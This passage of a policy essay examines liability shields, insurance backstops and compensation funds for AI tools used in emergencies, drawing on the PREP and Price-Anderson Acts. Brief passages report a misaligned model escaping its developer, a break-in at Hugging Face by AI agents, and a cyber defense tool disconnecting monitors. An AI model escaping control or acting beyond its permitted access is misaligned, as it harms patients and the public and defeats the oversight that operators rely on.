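An AI developer might cause the emergency it responds to, which vaccine makers do not normally do. Ramakrishnan mentions the first known case in which a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, escaped from an AI company and caused trouble outside. If a similar model disabled hospital computers across a region, its developer might also have the best tool for restoring them. A liability shield for all AI connected with the emergency could then protect the company from claims over the attack as well as the repair.

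A legislature could limit the shield to the response, as the PREP Act does, but that line would be harder to draw for AI. If a patient died because the restored records omitted an allergy, the family would have to show whether the attack or the repair had deleted that entry. The developer would probably hold the best evidence and would escape liability if the court blamed the repair.

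## What terms would an emergency shield for AI need?

A government should decide separately whether hospitals may use an AI tool early and whether people may sue over it, because early use can save lives even when immunity would lead to more deaths. Existing laws contain narrower terms than the PREP Act's, such as declarations that lapse after 120 days and a fund that pays victims first and seeks repayment from the responsible company later. The main alternative to immunity is the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents, under which reactor owners and their insurers make about $16 billion available to injured people. Several proposals would create a similar system for AI, but most cover disasters caused by AI, not AI used to respond to disasters.

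### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the AI triage tool would normally reach hospitals after 30 days of testing and then five days of negotiation over who would pay for injuries. Once in use, it saves two lives a day by getting the sickest patients to doctors sooner.

Authorization lets hospitals skip the testing and use the tool 30 days sooner, which saves 60 lives. It also leaves faults in the tool that testing would have caught, and these kill 30 people. Authorization saves 30 lives on balance, so the government should authorize the tool.

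Immunity removes the five days of negotiation, which saves ten more lives. But a developer that does not fear lawsuits checks its updates less carefully and takes longer to fix faults, so 15 more patients die. The government should not grant immunity, because it causes five more deaths than it prevents.

Officials who considered both measures as one package would probably get this wrong. The package saves 70 lives and loses 45, so it looks worthwhile, but authorization alone would save five more people.

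The answers change with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Early use: lives saved and lost | Immunity: lives saved and lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 30: authorize | 10 and 15: refuse |
| The tool saves four lives a day | 120 and 30: authorize | 20 and 15: grant |
| The tool saves one life every two days | 15 and 30: refuse | The question does not arise |
| Negotiations would take ten days | 60 and 30: authorize | 20 and 15: grant |
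| Close monitoring cuts the deaths from reduced care to six | 60 and 30: authorize | 10 and 6: grant |

The answer also changes if the developer refuses to supply the tool early without immunity. Authorization alone then saves nobody, while the full package saves 25 more lives than doing nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to threaten to refuse, and officials may not know whether they mean it. Officials can usefully test the threat by offering an indemnity that covers legal fees, which a developer that fears only the cost of lawsuits should accept.

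The length of the shield matters because its benefit comes at the start, while the reduction in care lasts as long as the immunity does. If the 15 deaths occurred evenly over 150 days of use, a shield that covered only the first 60 days would lead to six deaths and still save ten lives, provided the developer released the tool just as quickly.

Nobody has measured all these inputs for any AI tool. Hospitals could estimate a tool's benefits and faults by running it on their own patients without showing staff the results. The effects of immunity are harder to estimate. The study of nursing homes with immunity measured staff hours, not deaths. The clearest evidence on delay comes from 3M's respirators, but only 16 days passed between the FDA's permission and protection by statute. In a new emergency, officials would have to rely largely on the developer's own estimate of how long it would hold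 the tool back, and the developer would gain by exaggerating. The example also leaves out nonfatal injuries and the losses that families would bear themselves.

### Existing models for each term

Each term of a shield has a precedent that is generous to suppliers and another that requires more of them or does more for injured people.

| Term | More generous to suppliers | More protective of injured people |
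|---|---|---|
| Declaration | PREP Act: the health secretary can protect products for years | Cyber incident law: the homeland security secretary can act for up to 120 days at a time |
| Testing before use | Enforcement discretion: companies check their own products | SAFETY Act certification: officials review the design and safety analyses |
| Incident reports | Voluntary federal practices for AI agents | Illinois law: frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours |
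| Conduct outside the shield | PREP Act: willful misconduct only | District of Columbia pandemic law: gross negligence |
| Damages | PREP Act: almost none | Price-Anderson Act: the operator's insurer pays, then the whole industry |
| Compensation fund | PREP Act fund: depends on annual appropriations | Oil spill fund: the industry pays, and the fund pursues the responsible company |
| Bystanders | PREP Act: bars their claims too | Price-Anderson Act: any injured member of the public can claim |

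### Who declares the emergency and when it ends

Parts of the PREP Act's COVID-19 shield will outlast the public health emergency by more than six years. A 120-day limit, like the one on cyber declarations, would suit AI better because officials would have to review a tool's record before renewing its protection. Uses during a declaration should stay protected after it lapses, as they do under the PREP Act, or developers could not rely on the shield.

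The health secretary would also be an odd choice to judge a flood-warning system or a cyber defense tool. The law on emergency use authorizations lets the secretaries of health, defense and homeland security determine that an emergency exists. An AI shield could divide the power in the same way.

Developers need to know in advance whether they have protection. The SAFETY Act does this badly, because the homeland security secretary decides only after an attack whether it counts as terrorism. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, addresses a similar problem with government insurance for AI disasters. It recommends that Congress specify the type of failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies the event before any disaster. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which fought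 its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. They settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, only in 2024.

The declaration should also be specific about the product, as the Andes virus declaration was. An AI declaration would name the tool, its version and its purpose, so that a declaration for triage software did not protect a general chatbot. Requiring a new declaration for every update would delay urgent repairs, so developers could be allowed to fix a fault immediately and submit test results within a few days.

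### Testing before use

The FDA chose to demand much more evidence for the COVID-19 vaccines than the law required. AI used outside medicine would usually have no regulator with the experience to do the same, so the law creating the shield would need to set a minimum standard of evidence.

The minimum test for the triage tool could be a silent trial. Ten hospitals with 500 patients a day each would collect 35,000 predictions in a week. If the tool wrongly recommended sending home one patient in 1,000, the trial would include about 35 such errors, and doctors could find many of them by checking what happened to the patients. On the earlier figures, a week's delay would lead to 14 deaths, so the trial is worthwhile if it prevents more than 14 of the 30 deaths from skipped testing. A two-day trial would reduce the deaths from delay to four but include only about ten errors.

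AI agents, which take actions on their own, need different checks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building a way to stop it quickly and testing its controls before deployment. A shield could make these practices compulsory. A hospital that limited its cyber defense tool's access in this way would not have let the tool disconnect bedside monitors.

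Some laws already attach safety conditions to protection. Officials must confirm that a military contractor meets the government's safety requirements before indemnifying it for unusually hazardous work. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify companies' safety practices, which would give officials a supply of trained inspectors before an emergency. The inspectors would still need data on the new disease or attack to judge whether a tool worked against it.

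### Monitoring and incident reports

Hospitals may never learn that a patient they sent home has died, so an emergency shield should require someone to track what happens to these patients. A hospital could check which patients returned or died within three days of a low-risk rating and report the results to the developer and the government.

Reporting rules written for AI agents would miss many of these cases. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A triage tool that wrongly rates a breathless woman as low risk has done its assigned task badly, which is not a control incident. A shield would need its own definition of a reportable incident that includes wrong advice and missed warnings.

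Existing rules can also miss serious incidents that do involve agents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, preserve specified data and let independent investigators examine serious cases.

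Deadlines for reporting failures should match the pace of an emergency. The RISE Act allows 30 days to disclose a new kind of failure, which would be too slow for a triage tool. CSIS reports that a 2026 Illinois law gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical incidents. Even in 72 hours, a hospital network that sees 500 patients a day would use the tool on 1,500 people.

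A developer that reports a fault may hand evidence to people who want to sue it. Aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year, and NASA removes details that identify them. Filing a report also gives them some protection from enforcement. CSIS recommends a similar voluntary database for AI. It also recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which plaintiffs could not obtain for lawsuits.

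Keeping reports out of court could leave an injured patient's family without the best evidence. The law could protect the report and still give the family the patient's records and the tool's logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by insurers, AI companies and researchers, recommends that companies record each version of a system, its inputs and its outputs. Without these records, an insurer or a court would have little more than the company's account of what went wrong.

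### Conduct outside the shield

The PREP Act gives manufacturers a defense if regulators have not acted against them. That defense would be especially damaging outside medicine, where most AI has no regulator that could act.

It would be better for the shield to exclude gross negligence, not just willful misconduct. Developers would then be protected for ordinary mistakes made under pressure, but not for ignoring an obvious danger. The shield should also exclude developers that hide known faults, falsify test results or keep a tool running after officials order them to stop. Ordinary law should apply to any use outside the declared purpose.

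Broader exceptions make a shield less valuable to suppliers, because a plaintiff can allege gross negligence in almost any case and the developer must then pay lawyers to contest it. They also do not guarantee that serious complaints will succeed, as the sons of Jack Rose found when they sued his nursing home in Iowa. Clear conditions, such as a completed silent trial, would reduce these disputes, because a court can more easily check whether a developer ran the trial than judge how careless the developer was.

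### The Price-Anderson model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was also a response to suppliers that feared ruinous claims, but it requires them to arrange money for the people they might injure. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* makes this financial protection a condition of a commercial reactor's license.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding for accidents at large reactors. The owner of each site must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide $15.5 billion, and a 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

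If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the other $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor, including reactors that had nothing to do with the accident. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so they could take more than six years to pay the full $158 million per reactor, and injured people might have to wait.

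Nuclear plant owners must accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public, so injured people don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defenses. In return, their liability stops at the combined limit. According to an opinion in the Three Mile Island litigation, reproduced on FindLaw, courts cannot award punitive damages against a defendant the United States must indemnify.

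Some proposals for AI overstate the promise to the public by describing the federal government as a third layer that pays everything above the limit. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The system has had one major test. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. No accident has required money from the second layer.

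A worse accident could exhaust the available money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the Act an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that it gives victims an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

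The Act's effect on safety is less clear. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the government set its indemnity fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so owners gained nothing by running a plant more safely. Private insurers judged the risk better. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate later proved roughly right. Since AI systems change much faster than reactors, a good estimate for one model might not hold for its successor.

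### Immunity, a cap or an indemnity

Suppose a faulty update to the triage tool kills 40 patients, and their families prove gross negligence or whatever else the law requires. Courts award $5 million for each death, or $200 million in total. The developer has $50 million of insurance and $10 million of its own. Each rule leaves the families with a different amount:

| Rule | Families receive | Developer and insurer pay | Government pays |
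|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | $60 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damages cap of $50 million, with required insurance | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Indemnity above $50 million of required insurance | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million |

The cap and the indemnity protect the developer equally, but the families receive four times as much under the indemnity. The SAFETY Act uses a cap, and Haykel suggests one for AI developers that pass an outside audit. A cap suits a government that wants to limit its own spending, but the families then bear the cost.

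Neither rule gives the developer a financial reason to prevent losses above $50 million. The government therefore needs to make testing a condition of the shield and keep a right to recover money from grossly negligent developers, much as the 1976 swine flu law let it recover from negligent companies.

A cap set at the amount of insurance available would be low for AI today. According to CSIS, specialist AI insurers will cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. Many emergency tools would come from much smaller companies, for which the nuclear system offers a precedent. Under current rules, reactors below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays further damages up to a total of $560 million. A similar rule could let a small developer supply a triage tool without having to buy insurance it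 could not afford.

### Published proposals to insure AI disasters

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI but calibrate it only after an incident database shows how large the losses are. Companies and insurers would pay first, and the government would cover only losses above their share. As an illustration, CSIS cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy* for a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but says the order of payment matters more than the exact figures. In that report, similar sums describe the nuclear system, and nobody appears to have worked out suitable ones for AI. The nuclear industry spreads its $15 billion second layer over 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to provide the same amount, each would owe up to $3 billion.

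*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that leading developers form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Since each would help pay for the others' disasters, they would have a reason to insist on safe practices. If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the rest of the industry could pay the remaining claims. The report also considers catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market, so they would probably be a small supplement.

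The case for government help depends partly on how large AI losses could become. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the same group's severe-event scenario involves about $100 billion in direct losses. The group's lead company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown. CSIS also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a private AI market to develop as cyber insurance did.

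A promise to cover losses can make companies less careful before any loss occurs, so CSIS is too quick to say that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and nobody needs it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence of this effect from the federal terrorism insurance program, which it regards as a plain subsidy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a similar backstop for AI would provide the most money but has the weakest political prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Industry pools could form sooner.

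Trout's 2024 proposal would charge developers of the largest models for the government's promise, with a fee for each training run based on a regular survey of experts' risk estimates. Developers would take part in the survey, but officials could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research. A survey could set fees before an emergency, but it would be much less useful for judging a new triage tool in the first week of a pandemic.

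Other proposals rely on compulsory private insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that premiums would make them face the cost in advance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would limit the requirement to catastrophes and bar developers from meeting it through insurers they alone own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses and strict liability for some harms.

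These plans mostly address disasters that AI causes. They would help an emergency shield mainly by putting insurers, pools and prices in place beforehand. Officials could then require a developer to join an existing pool on the day they authorized its tool, instead of negotiating insurance from scratch as they did in 1976.

### A compensation fund and protection for bystanders

An indemnity helps only people who can win a lawsuit. A patient harmed by an AI tool's unforeseeable error might have no claim, so a shield would also need a no-fault fund. That fund should avoid two flaws of the federal fund for emergency products, which gives people only one year from using a product to apply and does not pay their lawyers. Patients may not know that software helped decide their treatment, so hospitals should have to tell them, and the deadline to apply should start when they do.

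Proving cause would still be difficult, so an AI fund could use an injury table like the one for routine vaccines. The fund could presume that the triage tool caused a patient's death if the tool rated the patient as low risk, the hospital sent the patient home, and the patient died of the declared disease within three days. Some of those patients would have died anyway, so the fund would pay some families whom the tool had not harmed.

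A fund modeled on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could pay victims of AI errors quickly while still holding companies responsible. As Haykel explains, the oil industry finances that fund, which pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund could be financed by developers paying a levy on tools they sell and the treasury paying for tools that the government orders hospitals to use. Haykel warns that the safest companies might stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid paying for riskier rivals. Making membership a condition of the shield would reduce that problem, though companies that did not want the shield could still stay out.

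Bystanders need the right to sue as well as a fund, because they had no chance to refuse the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a family living near a reactor can claim for injury, property damage and the cost of evacuating, even though it has no contract with the owner. Similarly, a shield for a flood-warning system could let residents sue the developer over a failed warning while barring the county from doing so, with an indemnity to pay damages beyond the developer's insurance. Hospital patients should have the same rights, because people who arrive at a crowded emergency department can rarely choose the software that sorts them.
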